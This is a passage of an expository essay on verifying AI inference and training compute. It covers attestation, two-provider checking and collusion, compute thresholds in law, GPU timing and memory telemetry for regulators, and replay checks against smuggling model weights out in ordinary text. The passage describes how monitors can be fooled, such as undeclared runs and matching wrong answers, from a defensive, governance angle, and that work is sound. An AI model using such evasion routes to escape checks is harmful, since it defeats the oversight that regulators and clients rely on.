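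Secure hardware is still a considerable obstacle for a remote intruder or a provider that only wants to save money, and it takes much less time than a proof. But nobody can calculate an error bound for it. Attestation can look reliable until someone publishes an attack, and then the client can't tell which earlier attestation reports were genuine.

### A second provider

A client that gives the same job to two providers and settles disputes by refereed delegation has to assume that at least one of them is honest. It can't test this from the results, because two matching wrong answers look the same to it as two matching correct ones.

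Two providers running the same job can return matching wrong answers without conspiring. Suppose each returns a wrong result in one job out of 1,000, for unrelated reasons. Both will be wrong in about one job in a million. If they use the same serving program and a bug in it gives both the same wrong result in one job out of 10,000, joint failures become about a hundred times as common, and the client will accept the wrong results because they match. Bit-exact software, which makes honest providers easier to compare, also makes them reproduce the same bug exactly.

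Providers with different owners and software are less likely to fail together, but it can be hard to confirm that they are separate, since one may rent its GPUs from the other or both may rent from the same wholesaler.

Collusion is even harder to detect when the two servers are supposed to keep an input secret, as in the pairing scheme and in the inference system from Gupta, Katz and Miers. The servers can collude and still return correct results, so checking the results cannot reveal the collusion.

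### How much computing, and for what purpose

Governments have started to base legal duties on the amount of computing used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. It also generally requires developers to document the computing resources they used. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These duties fall on the model's developer and don't require the company that rents out the chips to show that the answers or weights it returns are correct.

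A regulator or treaty partner who wants to verify a developer's declared total of training compute needs different evidence than a client does. A developer could prove every step of a declared training run and train a second model on other chips without declaring it. The proof would be valid even though the declared total was too low.

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tried to estimate how busy a GPU is without trusting the GPU or the computer that controls it. In one of their methods, a challenger, such as a regulator, generates random matrices and sends the GPU a puzzle that requires multiplying them. The challenger then checks the product with five rounds of Freivalds' test and records how long the answer took. If the test vectors contain only 0s and 1s and the arithmetic is exact, a wrong product passes all five rounds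 with probability at most 1/32.

The time is the more important measurement. For example, the challenger might accept the GPU if it takes two seconds or less per solution, averaged over many rounds. A longer average suggests that other work is competing for the same circuits. The challenger needs many rounds because finding a solution depends partly on luck, so the times vary widely even on a GPU doing no other work.

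On an H100, puzzles using matrices with 32,768 rows and columns took longer when a language model was running on the same chip, and larger models caused longer delays. Matrix puzzles are useful here because they use the same circuits that perform most AI computation. Monfared and colleagues also tried two kinds of puzzle that mainly use other parts of the chip.

Their fourth method tests memory. The challenger stores 60 gigabytes of random data on the GPU and, at unpredictable times, asks for a calculation that needs all of it. If the operator has moved the data to the computer's main memory to make room for a model, the answer arrives more than 350 milliseconds late. When a 72-billion-weight model shared the GPU, part of the data no longer fit and the delay was clear.

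Each method interferes with legitimate use. The puzzles run continuously, so they use power and slow down the customer's model. The memory test uses little power but reserves most of the memory on an 80-gigabyte H100.

Monfared and colleagues don't give rates of false alarms or missed violations, leave formal thresholds to future work, and state that their measurements don't prove correct execution. A delay shows that something else is using the chip, but not whether it is a forbidden training run or an ordinary chatbot. The methods also can't count GPUs that the challenger doesn't know about, so a treaty would first need a reliable inventory of chips. For now, these measurements could help an inspector decide where to look, but they are poor grounds for an accusation.

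Inference checks may also help detect the theft of a model's weights. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose replaying answers to catch an attacker who smuggles the weights out hidden in ordinary text. For a 30-billion-weight model, they estimate that staying undetected would slow the theft more than 200-fold.

### Whether to require proofs now

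The case for requiring cryptographic verification starts from evidence that commercial services often don't match the models they advertise and that customers can rarely tell why. The potential harm grows when software acts on the answers without a person reading them, as in the trading example in *TensorCommitments*. Contracts and secure hardware are weakest against a determined attacker, and requiring cryptographic verification would give providers a reason to improve the tools for it.

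Sceptics can point out that the large-model proofs described earlier took 17 to 95 times as long as running the model, whereas well-configured secure hardware slows it by a few percent. Rinberg and colleagues called such proofs impractical for production in 2025, when models of Llama 2's size needed hundreds to thousands of seconds per token. Sable is faster, but the overhead is still too high for everyday use. The tools are also immature. Researchers have found serious flaws in published schemes and their implementations, including a scheme published with security proofs at a leading conference. A law that required a particular scheme could force providers to keep using it after it was broken. Large providers also have much to lose from being caught, which makes systematic cheating less likely, though it doesn't rule out bugs or intruders.

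The sceptics' objections to proving every answer are sound, but they are much weaker against a rule that providers commit to their weights and keep a record of each run for later audits. In *IMMACULATE* and *CommitLLM*, keeping such records slowed the service far less than proving every answer would. An auditor could check a random sample of runs with whatever method is best at the time, so the rule wouldn't depend on one proof system.

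Such a rule would need the same safeguards as any other sampled audit, and it would do little about a single altered answer. For the few decisions where one wrong answer could do lasting damage, a client could reasonably pay for a full proof of the answer, even at today's prices.
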